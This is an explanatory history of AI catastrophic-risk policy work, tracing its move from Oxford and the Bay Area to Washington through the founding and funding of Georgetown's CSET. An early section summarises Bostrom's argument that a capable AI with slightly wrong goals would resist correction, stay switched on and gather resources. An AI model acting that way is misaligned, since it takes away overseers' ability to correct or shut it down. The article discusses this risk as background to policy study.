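# How AI catastrophic-risk policy work moved from Oxford and the Bay Area to Washington

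## Where was AI catastrophic-risk policy work done before 2019?

Policy work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) aims to work out what governments, companies and international bodies should do about the worst harms AI could cause. In the 2010s few people did this work, and most of them worked in Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area. From 2019 they and their funders focused much of their effort on Washington, beginning with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University.

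A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or societal collapse, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the second term in *Existential Risks* (2002). Under his definition, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk more narrowly, as human extinction only, and uses a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that would set civilisation back (definitions reproduced in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024).

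AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and norms that steer how people build and use AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who led the Oxford group on the subject, distinguished it from AI safety in *AI Governance* (2018). He wrote that safety researchers work on the technical question of how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions around the people who build and use it, and whether those people have the incentives, time and training to do so well.

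### Why some researchers thought AI dangerous

The argument that reached the widest public, in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an extremely capable system could pursue almost any goal, including a worthless one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a capable system would serve nearly any goal better by staying switched on, gathering resources and stopping people from changing the goal. If both are true, a machine far more intelligent than its makers and with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction and probably the means to do so.

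This argument was reasoned from premises, and nobody in 2014 had a system on which to test it. A reader who doubts that advanced AI will pursue goals so single-mindedly can reject it from the start. Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's institute, had such doubts. He argued in a 2019 report that most uses of AI have little need for an agent with goals, and that engineers and companies were more likely to build a collection of separate services.

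Dafoe gave a broader list of dangers, with four sources of catastrophic risk. The first was lasting totalitarianism, which surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make possible. The second was war between great powers, perhaps nuclear, if AI made a first strike tempting or sped up a crisis beyond human control. The third was superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values. The fourth was a slow erosion of values, as competition forces everyone to trade what they care about for power and wealth. Only the third depends on the argument of *Superintelligence*. An official who found that book far-fetched could still worry about the first two, which probably made the subject easier to bring into government.

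Dafoe's timelines came from a survey of AI researchers that he had helped run. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that machines would beat humans at every task within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two. Dafoe warned that the respondents had no known record of good forecasting. He argued that the stakes were enormous and that hardly any scholars were studying the problem, without claiming that extreme dangers were likely.

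### Oxford

In 2005 the technology writer James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a journalist's profile of Bostrom. A small part of the money funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed. The fullest account of what followed is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history that its author warns is not unbiased. In the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. The first big project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

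AI became the main subject more or less by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He circulated a draft at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind also spoke, and the chapter became the bestseller *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation, later gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second sum was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI closed in 2024 without spending a large part of it, because the faculty was slow to hire and later froze hiring.

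Dafoe came in 2017 to set up the governance group. Sandberg recalls that his colleagues had by then concluded that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since somebody would still have to get companies and states to use it. The group, which came to call itself GovAI, reported five full-time researchers and more than ten pieces of research for 2018. In 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's administrative rules and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

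Its audience was mostly European and academic, and included many sympathisers. Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, Bostrom attended a technology summit convened by the French president, and FHI staff appeared before the UK Parliament. The team also gave six talks in one year at conferences of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its contact with the United States came mainly through work on China. Jeffrey Ding's report on Chinese AI strategy led to an invitation to lecture at Georgetown to what GovAI called "DC policy-making circles", and he, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner warned in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as a zero-sum race.

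### The Bay Area

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was the oldest of the Californian groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known figure, had argued for years that a superhuman machine might destroy humanity, and its staff worked mainly on the mathematics of preventing that. In 2015 they wrote a paper with Stuart Armstrong of FHI on how to build a system that lets people correct it. Policy was secondary, but MIRI published Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leo Szilard and the danger of nuclear weapons as an example of reducing risk. MIRI's ideas reached policy largely through the work of others, such as Dafoe, who cited that study and thanked Yudkowsky among his readers.

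Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mattered mainly as a funder. It also had staff who worked on policy, including Toner, a research analyst who advised policymakers and other grantmakers on AI. Some of its money reached Washington before 2019. According to *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's write-up of its first grant to CSET, the foundation had paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a report on the dangers of military technology that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

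The third Bay Area group was at OpenAI, the San Francisco AI laboratory. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the best-known policy report of the period, had 26 authors, including people from OpenAI, Oxford, Open Philanthropy and the Center for a New American Security. Seven listed FHI as an employer and four listed its sister centre at Cambridge. Three came from OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic.

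### Two documents from 2018

The malicious-use report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. It covered only deliberate harm from technology that already existed or could plausibly exist within five years, which excluded accidents, races between developers and nearly everything in *Superintelligence*. The report predicted that AI would change attacks in three ways. AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out; the standard example was fraudulent emails written for one victim. It would also allow attacks that no human team could manage, such as steering a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. The report examined these effects on digital, physical and political security, with political security covering propaganda, faked video and surveillance.

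Brundage and colleagues ended with four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take seriously that their work can serve harmful ends, and let that influence what they study and whom they warn.
- The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

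More than 50 news outlets covered the report. But none of its four recommendations named an agency, a bill or a budget, so an official who agreed with all of them would have had little to act on right away. More specific ideas later in the report, such as government monitoring of AI hardware, appeared as questions for further research.

The vagueness was partly deliberate. Toner, a co-author, told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, that the group had wanted a report that people everywhere could support, with clear villains. So they chose the framing "malicious use", which in her view left out surveillance by states. She thought it would be much harder to separate the two by 2019, when the Chinese government was using AI against Muslims in Xinjiang.

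The second document, Dafoe's research agenda, came out in August 2018, and in it he set out what the new field should study. He compared the task to planning a city: somebody has to know the price and strength of steel, somebody has to understand what developers and residents want and how they might block each other, and somebody has to draw the master plan. The agenda accordingly has three clusters:

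- **The technical landscape.** What advanced AI might be able to do, and whether its abilities would arrive gradually or all at once; how to measure and forecast progress; and AI safety, including what it would cost and whether outsiders could check it.
- **AI politics.** Domestic politics, from surveillance and inequality to public opinion; the international political economy, in which states might come to back national AI champions; and international security, above all the risk of an AI race and the ways to avoid or end one.
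- **AI ideal governance.** The values that a global system should serve, the institutions that could serve them, and visions attractive enough for rival powers to agree on. Dafoe called this the least developed cluster, both in his paper and among researchers.

Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes, and he mentioned effective altruists by name. Under international security, he sketched four models of a world authority for AI: a body that sets safety standards; one that also checks compliance and authorises sanctions; one strong enough to enforce the rules itself; and one that holds a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. He then asked what might lead great powers to give up so much control. He was also somewhat alarmed by the prospect that governments would come to see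 AI as a matter of national security, and thought it should be studied, since belief in AI's military value could by itself start a race in which developers cut corners on safety.

These are good questions, but they don't help a congressional aide prepare for a hearing. Dafoe seems to have noticed this gap. In slides for a June 2019 talk, he added a fourth part, "Policy", to the three clusters and described it as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions (Dafoe 2019).

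### How Washington works

Near-term action in the United States can start in several places. Congress has 535 voting members, 100 in the Senate and 435 in the House. They do most of their detailed work in committees, each of which covers particular subjects, such as the armed services or commerce. A bill that its committee ignores usually fails. Members rely on congressional staffers, who research issues, prepare questions for hearings and often draft the bills. Once a law has passed, an agency such as the Department of Commerce writes the detailed rules and enforces them. The president can also act without a vote by issuing an executive order, a written instruction to the agencies. An executive order is faster than a law, but it cannot give an agency powers or money that Congress has withheld, and the next president can revoke it.

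Think tanks research policy questions for officials and legislators, usually without lobbying for particular bills, and their staff often come from government or go into it. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that a policy document needs approval from people with different aims, so anyone trying to get it through has to know who signs off and what each of them cares about. She noted that members of Congress care a lot about re-election.

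Technical knowledge is scarce in Congress. In 1995 Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory body on technical questions. A staffer may cover many unrelated subjects, and technology companies can pay machine-learning engineers far more than congressional offices can.

In 2019, Toner testified before a commission that Congress had set up to watch the risks of dealing with China. She mainly argued that AI is a very general set of methods, which researchers mostly publish openly, and that officials would be wrong to treat it like a rocket design that could be kept inside the country. She suggested replacing "AI" in any sentence with "advanced statistics" to see whether the sentence still made sense. The commissioners' questions, which she received in advance, impressed her, though she suspected that their staff deserved some of the credit. Draft reports by her new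 colleagues at CSET already covered much of what the commission had asked. Toner was building a think tank and had every reason to see a demand for one, but the commission's questions are fair evidence that the demand existed.

### What "moved" means

Toner went from Open Philanthropy to Washington after nine months in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's group, but few of the organisations moved. MIRI stayed in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy and OpenAI stayed in San Francisco. The changes were in where new money went, where new jobs opened and whose questions researchers tried to answer. Open Philanthropy had given FHI £13.3 million in 2018, and in January 2019 it committed $55 million to CSET. Work continued in Oxford, where FHI was at its most crowded in October 2019. It had about 40 staff around that time, with desks wherever they would fit.

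## Why was a security think tank founded at Georgetown in 2019?

Open Philanthropy expected the US government to start making large decisions about AI and doubted that officials would get good advice, so it gave CSET $55 million over five years to advise them. Muehlhauser (2019), who had investigated the grant for the foundation, announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then, according to Wiblin and Harris. By comparison, a Berkeley centre for technical AI safety research received about $12 million over five years when the foundation renewed its support in 2021 (Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* reproduces the grant record).

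### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept moving quickly, people would demand government action more often. The government's response could do a lot of good or a lot of harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. So the foundation paid for people who would understand the technology and be available when those details came up, rather than promoting a particular policy.

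The rest of the case was about who would make the decisions. Open Philanthropy thought that officials in national security and foreign policy often treated technological superiority as the same thing as security, a criticism it shared with Danzig's *Technology Roulette*. A country with the best AI in the world can still have an accident with it, or suffer from what Danzig called emergent effects, which appear in a whole system but not in any single part. He gave the First World War as an example. For AI, Open Philanthropy had in mind arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. The foundation counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks from advanced AI, and thought that single-mindedly pursuing superiority could make them much worse.

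This was a reason to work with security officials in particular, but the plan was risky because a think tank that answers officials' questions will spend much of its time on what they already care about. In July 2019 Toner told Wiblin and Harris that conversations with officials drove many of CSET's choices of topic, and that much of the early work was about competition between the United States and China. When Wiblin and Harris asked about machines that could reason generally, as people do, she said this was interesting to read about at weekends but not part of her day job. CSET's first projects were therefore not closely related to the dangers that had justified the grant.

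Open Philanthropy recorded three goals for the centre:

- Assess developments in key technologies around the world, especially in the countries that US policymakers watch.
- Write reports and give briefings that suit policy audiences and contain practical options.
- Prepare staff, students, faculty and affiliates for important policy jobs.

Under the last goal, the funder could count it as a success if a researcher left CSET for a government post.

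### Why Georgetown?

When Georgetown University announced CSET, its founding director, Jason Matheny, said that on AI "demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". Some analysis already came from Oxford, where Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. But officials in Washington often wanted narrower analysis, and Toner described Dafoe's group at Oxford as concerned with somewhat bigger and more global questions.

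Immigration was Toner's main example. Many officials wanted to know how the United States could attract and keep AI researchers. A CSET fellow was studying the conditions on particular visas and the steps from student status to permanent residence, and the project was looking for changes that agencies could make without a new law. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that such work was underrated, because the people with the power to decide had no time to develop specific options. With a white paper that listed three changes ready to adopt, they wouldn't have to. Writing one requires knowing how the agencies work, which is easier to learn in Washington than in Oxford or Berkeley.

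Georgetown had security specialists on its faculty, alumni throughout the government and a good reputation among the officials CSET wanted to reach. Joel Hellman, dean of its School of Foreign Service, was keen to host the centre. The university's reputation also reassured recruits who might have hesitated to join an organisation that was still working out what to do. Georgetown says it was chosen over several other top-25 universities, which it doesn't name, because of its role in Washington policy and its commitment to ethics.

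The founders also looked for a subject that others weren't already covering well. They considered biotechnology but thought the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was already doing excellent work on it. They saw quantum computing and hypersonic weapons as possible later subjects. Toner even allowed that AI might fade from relevance as blockchain had, in which case CSET would move on to something else.

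### The founding team

Matheny had been Assistant Director of National Intelligence and run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He had also co-chaired the task force that wrote the government's 2016 strategy for AI research. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him and concluded they found him credible. These leaders spoke on background, so outsiders cannot check what they said. Unlike most intelligence officials, he had also worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, which supports research on growing animal products from cells. Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

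Two other founders brought intelligence experience. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been a manager at IARPA and chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. His team gathered open data on research papers, investments, job postings and CVs, on the theory that intelligence agencies might have overlooked it because it was public. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, and had taught Chinese at Georgetown. With him, CSET could work from Chinese sources instead of English-language newspaper reports about them.

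Michael Sulmeyer brought knowledge of the Pentagon to CSET. He had directed plans and operations for cyber policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and had worked on arms control. Jamie Baker had spent 15 years as a judge on the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces and had served on the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar, had written a book on cybersecurity and relations between states. Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had consulted for several agencies, including the Joint Staff.

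In July 2019 CSET had no specialist in the foundations of machine learning and was still trying to hire one. In the meantime it asked outside fellows, two of them at leading AI laboratories, to catch its technical mistakes.

Toner was CSET's link to Open Philanthropy and to Dafoe's group in Oxford. An Australian with a degree in chemical engineering, she had been interested for some years in AI and national security, which seemed to her more concrete and tractable than AI policy in general. She left Open Philanthropy to spend time in Beijing, where two friends studying machine learning at Tsinghua University told her that American companies offered by far the best internships, so good that they probably wouldn't get one. This matched her later argument in Washington that the United States would win the competition for AI talent unless it threw away its advantage. She was still in China when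 she accepted the chance to work with Matheny as CSET's director of strategy and plans.

She then needed credentials that counted in Washington. In 2019 she was about to start a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, and she advised others who were serious about such work to get a graduate degree too. She told Wiblin and Harris that everyone in the Bay Area seemed to want to be a child prodigy, while getting older helped her career in Washington. Her nationality was a bigger obstacle, because the security clearances that mattered for her work required US citizenship. She also suspected that her months in China would count against her if she ever applied, so the experience that made her useful on China could keep her out of some of the government jobs for which CSET hoped to prepare people.

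### The National Security Commission on AI

Matheny could also reach Congress through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president on what AI meant for security and defence. While running CSET, then a very new think tank, he was one of the commissioners writing recommendations for Congress. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, which delivered its final report in March 2021. (Toner testified in 2019 before a different commission, on relations with China.)

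In August 2021 CSET listed the commission, the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee among the bodies that had cited its research. The citations show that people in government used the work. But CSET's director sat on the commission, so the commission's citations are weaker evidence of CSET's reputation than the others.

### Open Philanthropy's reservations

Open Philanthropy published four reservations along with its case for the grant. One was that the grant might be premature, because it is hard to give useful advice on new technologies and the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood. CSET avoided most of this difficulty by advising on more immediate and concrete matters, such as visas. It also urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop a national test bed for AI products and write technical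 standards for safety and reliability. This was probably the early advice closest to Open Philanthropy's worry about accidents.

There is some outside evidence that officials listened to CSET, though I think it shows access more than influence. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a recommendation written for donors, describes how CSET researchers joined workshops where the Defense Department was drafting ethical principles for its use of AI. The department published the principles in early 2020. One of them emphasises reliability, safety and security, and the supporting documents list two CSET members as consultants. Founders Pledge found no in-depth analysis of CSET's contribution or the principles' value, and it disclosed that it had itself received grants from Open Philanthropy.

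CSET could clearly give advice that officials wanted in 2019. In its early days, though, it mostly did not address the separate question of whether anyone could yet give useful advice about the most extreme risks.

Open Philanthropy also worried that heavy government involvement in AI might be premature and harmful, and that CSET could bring it on just by drawing attention to AI and security. It trusted CSET to communicate carefully, and the early record fits that trust. Toner argued against broad restrictions on AI research and thought it very unlikely that the government should lead the debate about how openly researchers publish. Congress passed no general law regulating AI development during the five years of the grant, but this is weak evidence about CSET's influence, since Congress seldom regulates a new technology quickly. By 2025 some CSET staff were worried about too little regulation.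 Three of its researchers argued in *The Hill* that a moratorium on state AI laws would stifle innovation and could endanger national security (CSET 2026).

The reservation about Matheny was the most clearly tested, because he later left CSET. Open Philanthropy wrote that his leadership contributed substantially to its case for support, and that it would have to reconsider that support if he left. Founders Pledge likewise gave his abilities as its main reason for recommending CSET. In 2021 he left for the White House, where he worked on technology and national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. He later led the RAND Corporation.

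That January Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million and still described it as led by Matheny. In August, with Murdick as director, it gave $38.92 million over three years. The public record of the August grant doesn't name a director or mention the earlier condition. The foundation may have reconsidered in private and liked what it found, but it didn't publish its reasons. Murdick told Georgetown's student newspaper that the first grant had been a risk and that the new money was "validation" (The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). He had an interest in saying so, and the size of the grant is better evidence that Open Philanthropy no longer thought the centre depended on one man. A move from CSET to the White House was also a good result by the foundation's third goal.

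The remaining reservation was that any new organisation would face significant challenges, many of them unexpected, which is too general to test.

### How much did Open Philanthropy give?

Open Philanthropy's three grants up to August 2021 add up to $101.92 million: $55 million, $8 million and $38.92 million. Other accounts differ because they count different things, or round:

| Figure | Where it appears | How it fits |
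|---|---|---|
| $55 million | Coverage of the launch | The first grant alone |
| $42 million | CSET and The Hoya, 2021 | The August 2021 increase, which Open Philanthropy records as $38.92 million |
| More than $100 million | CSET and The Hoya, 2021 | Total funding from 2019 to 2025 |

Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* confirms the $38.92 million. Neither CSET nor the foundation explains the roughly $3 million gap between the two August figures. The total passes $100 million with either figure, but only if it includes the $8 million from January. An entry on the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* page puts the increase at more than $50 million, which looks like an attempt to combine the two 2021 grants.

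### Growth, donors and leadership up to 2026

By August 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former employees were working at the National Security Council, at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and in Congress. Murdick told The Hoya that more than 70 Georgetown students had worked as research assistants. CSET now says it grew into the world's largest research organisation working on AI policy.

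Murdick credited some of this to the form of the funding, which let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables for a client. It also made CSET dependent on one donor, Open Philanthropy. The Hewlett Foundation committed $5 million over five years to a project on AI and cybersecurity that began in January 2020 (CSET), and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave grants of $250,000 and $500,000 (CSET), but both gave much less than Open Philanthropy.

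CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors into bands by the amount they gave, and in September 2026 Open Philanthropy was the only one above $10 million. If every other donor had given the most its band allows, their combined total would have been about $66 million, compared with Open Philanthropy's $101.92 million. The smaller donors include companies with an interest in AI policy, such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI, which each gave less than $200,000. Google's charitable arm and the Musk Foundation each gave at least $1 million. CSET says that policymakers' questions and its own researchers determine its agenda, and that it doesn't lobby for specific actions.

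Murdick led the centre until 2025. Toner succeeded him as interim executive director on 2 September that year (CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*). She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but by August CSET's *Helen Toner* page listed her as executive director. The centre kept strong ties to the security establishment under her. Cara LaPointe, the new director of analysis, came from the Navy, where she had directed strategic assessment (HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*). A new advisory board included Alan Estevez, a former Under Secretary of Commerce.

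After a strategic review, CSET chose four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology sectors, the responsible use of AI in national security, a project to draw insights from data on scientific research, and the security and governance of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Its work on frontier AI had already brought it closer to the concerns behind its first grant. In the summer of 2025, it held a closed-door workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a subject much closer to what Toner read on weekends in 2019 than to her job at the time.

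## What did researchers write in Washington instead of academic papers?

Researchers at CSET mostly wrote short reports for officials. They also translated Chinese documents, testified to Congress and its commissions, and answered agencies' requests for comment. By December 2023 CSET had published more than 200 reports, 190 translations and 80 blog posts and data snapshots, according to its guide for new readers.

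A scholar usually picks a question that other scholars care about and may take years to answer it. CSET's researchers tried to start from a decision that someone in government was about to make, and an answer was of little use once the decision had been made. The forms compare roughly as follows, though lengths and times vary a lot between pieces.

| Form | Main reader | Length | Time to produce | Review | Decision it serves |
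|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | Other scholars | 20 to 40 pages | Often more than a year | Anonymous referees, who can block it | Usually none in particular |
| Issue brief | Officials and congressional staffers | 10 to 40 pages, summary first | Months | Colleagues and a few outside specialists | Which policy option to choose |
| Data brief | The same, plus journalists | About 10 pages and appendices | Months | The same | Whether a problem exists and how big it is |
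| Translation | Analysts who don't read Chinese | As long as the original | Days to months | The translation manager | Any that depends on what China has said or planned |
| Written testimony | Members of a committee or commission | A few pages to 20 | Weeks | Colleagues, then questions in public | A bill or recommendation the members are considering |
| Response to a request for comment | Agency staff | A few pages | Until the agency's deadline, often a month or two | Colleagues | The plan or rule the agency is drafting |

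Officials can take policy options directly from an issue brief, though a data brief may not contain any. The reports that CSET's guide lists for newcomers cover AI accidents, attacks against AI systems, and AI and biological risk, as well as chips, China and the technical workforce. So some of the dangers that motivated Open Philanthropy's grant reached officials in these forms.

In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Toner gave an example of the kind of decision she had in mind. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in Chinese technology, CSET asked officials how they would carry out the limits and whether they had the information to do it. A political scientist might have asked whether such limits work in general, but the officials had to know practical details, such as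 who would fill in which form.

Researchers often drew their testimony from the briefs. Toner prepared hers for the commission on China from her colleagues' drafts, and told Wiblin and Harris she was "just cribbing all of their answers". This made testimony quick to write, but some of the commission's evidence therefore came from research that CSET hadn't finished.

A request for comment is an agency's public invitation to respond to something it is drafting. CSET answered one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was planning the federal government's role in setting technical standards for AI. The law generally requires an agency to consider comments on a binding rule it proposes. But an agency can ignore responses to a less formal request for information, so a submitted comment is weak evidence of influence.

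### How CSET translates a Chinese document

Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, spent 14 years at the CIA in jobs including linguist, analyst and translation manager (CSET, *Ben Murphy*). His team translates Chinese sources that CSET's researchers need for their reports, and outsiders can request translations by submitting a link through a form. The service is free to the US government, universities and nonprofits, which can ask for a full translation, an excerpt or a summary.

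CSET reserves the right to decline translation requests, prioritize some over others, and limit who sees the results. The request form doesn't give reasons for these choices. The published translations tend to cover subjects CSET studies, and include China's 14th Five-Year Plan, a 2018 Ministry of Education plan for training AI specialists, and a local government's plan for "military-civil fusion", the policy of directing new technology towards military needs.

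Murphy keeps a translation glossary, which CSET released in December 2024 through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a public collection of datasets and tools. The glossary has more than 15,000 terms, and Murphy makes the final decision on all of them, according to ETO's *Documentation*. He usually gives a Chinese body the English name it uses for itself, but makes exceptions for names he considers misleading. CSET therefore calls the Communist Party's "Central Publicity Department" the "Central Propaganda Department". That choice is defensible, and many China specialists would make it, but a reader who sees only the translation may not realise that the name was changed. ETO also warns that Murphy isn't an expert in most of the technical fields involved, that many translations are tentative and that the glossary contains errors.

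CSET adds notes to some translations. When a Chinese ministry announced a group of experts on AI innovation, CSET translated the announcement and added what it could find in public sources about each member. Most American readers would have learned little more than names from the original. CSET posts translations on its website and gathers related ones in short posts. It may have made more than the 190 counted publicly, because requesters can ask CSET to leave its name off and CSET can restrict circulation.

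In 2018 the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published a series of articles on 35 technologies that China depended on importing. CSET's report *Chokepoints*, published in May 2022, translated the series into English for the first time. The series is very good evidence for an American official deciding which exports to restrict, because the Chinese state press itself listed the country's weak points. But the translation came out about four years after the original, so this form of writing isn't always fast.

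The last step, from a translation to a hearing or an agency paper, is the hardest to document. The publicly known users are mostly outside government. An article on Medium cited the Five-Year Plan, and Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* summarised China's draft rules on ethics reviews for AI research. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also includes CSET's translations in *Data Projects*, its list of data sources, which suggests that they appealed to people in both parties. Some officials presumably read the translations without citing them, since CSET offers them the service for free, but that wouldn't show that a translation changed a decision.

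### How well did a data brief predict?

*China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) gave numbers, which are easier to check. It estimated how many doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) Chinese and American universities would award in 2025. Remco Zwetsloot also co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* warning about zero-sum thinking, but readers can easily see a table of two countries' yearly totals as a contest.

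For China, the authors used the Ministry of Education's figures. They noted that some people doubt the ministry's data, and that they couldn't verify any specific problem. In recent years, for every 100 students who entered a STEM doctoral programme, about 93 had graduated six years later. In 2019, 83,134 students entered, and multiplying by the unrounded ratio gives 77,179 graduates in 2025.

The US government doesn't publish an equivalent count of entrants, so the researchers used a survey of graduate schools, in which new STEM enrolments grew by 2.85% a year. They assumed that the number of graduates would grow at the same rate six years later, from 33,759 in 2019 to 39,959 in 2025. On that projection, China would award nearly twice as many STEM doctorates as the United States in 2025.

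The authors also left out international students and compared China with American citizens and residents alone, which gave a ratio of more than three to one. This comparison seems to me the less useful of the two, because the authors report that at least 75% of the international students who earn American STEM doctorates have historically stayed in the country for ten years or more, and the United States benefits from their work.

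The size of the gap also depends heavily on which subjects count:

| Subjects counted | US, 2019 | China, 2019 | US, 2025 (projected) | China, 2025 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 33,759 | 49,498 | 39,959 | 77,179 |
| STEM without health sciences | 30,609 | 39,830 | 35,622 | 59,053 |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 43,398 | 41,890 | 49,538 | 61,326 |

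Zwetsloot and colleagues based their headline on the first row, which has the largest gap, about 37,000 doctorates. The gap falls to about 23,000 without the health sciences, and to about 12,000 under the third row's definition, which the National Science Board uses in its official reports. The Chinese figures for medicine include some clinical doctors and graduates in Chinese medicine, whom Zwetsloot and colleagues could not separate from researchers. They kept medicine because they expected many of these graduates to have real research experience. They disclosed this and put the three definitions side by side in the main text. China was ahead in 2025 on all three. Still, busy readers remember the headline, and Axios' *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021) repeated the figure of 77,000.

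The projection for China was too low, at least as far as 2022. ITIF's *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), a commentary from a Washington technology policy think tank, gives a Chinese total of more than 50,970 for 2022. ITIF's figures for earlier years match CSET's count without medicine, so the right comparison is probably with CSET's projection that also excludes medicine, which was 43,140. The reported total was about 18% higher.

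Official American statistics are consistent with this. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, uses a definition close to the one in the third row. According to its *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026), Chinese institutions awarded 53,000 doctorates in 2022, compared with CSET's projection of 45,153. American institutions awarded 45,000 in 2023, compared with a projection of 47,401, though the two American series classify subjects differently. Zwetsloot and colleagues had expected China to take the lead on this definition in 2023, but it was apparently ahead by 2022.

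The most likely cause of the error is the six-year delay. The authors had warned that their estimate might be conservative, because Chinese sources suggested that most doctoral students finish in three to five years. The choice of delay mattered because the number of entrants jumped after 2016 instead of growing steadily, and a six-year delay put the resulting jump in graduates too late. Redoing the calculation with a four-year delay, using the authors' figures for STEM with medicine, gives about 63,700 graduates in 2022 instead of 55,396, an increase of 15% that is close to the size of the error. Higher completion rates could also have contributed.

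The headline number for 2025, 77,179, is still hard to test. NCSES's *S&E doctoral degrees awarded, by selected country* (2026) has no Chinese figure even for 2023. If the delay was the problem, the 2025 number was probably too low as well. An official who relied on the brief in 2021 would have been right about the direction but underestimated the speed, which is a respectable result for a forecast built on two growth assumptions.

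The security implications of the count are much less certain. The authors wrote that the gap "could undermine U.S. long-term economic and national security". They had decent evidence that weak degrees were not simply inflating the Chinese total, since about 45% of China's doctoral graduates came from its most elite universities. They had much less evidence about what the graduates did next. Some studies suggested that most of those in private companies did little or no research, but fewer than half of American doctorate holders worked in research and development either. Linking the number of doctorates to national power requires a theory of how doctorates produce that power, and the brief has only a sentence or two on that.

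### Public datasets and Chinese military contracts

ETO was meant to let readers use public data to answer their own questions, not just read a brief on a question someone else chose. CSET's data team collects, cleans and links data for the centre's reports and publishes part of it on ETO. Besides the glossary, ETO offers a Map of Science, for exploring the world's research literature, and an explorer for the semiconductor supply chain, which came out in October 2022. Before these tools, CSET published a tracker of Chinese government budgets in 2021.

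Much of the labour in such datasets goes into dull problems, such as the same organisation appearing under many names. If the software doesn't match both "Google London" and "DeepMind" to Google, any count of Google's research will be too low. Toner told ChinaTalk that her team had used language models for this task, with careful checks, and had done far better than earlier attempts.

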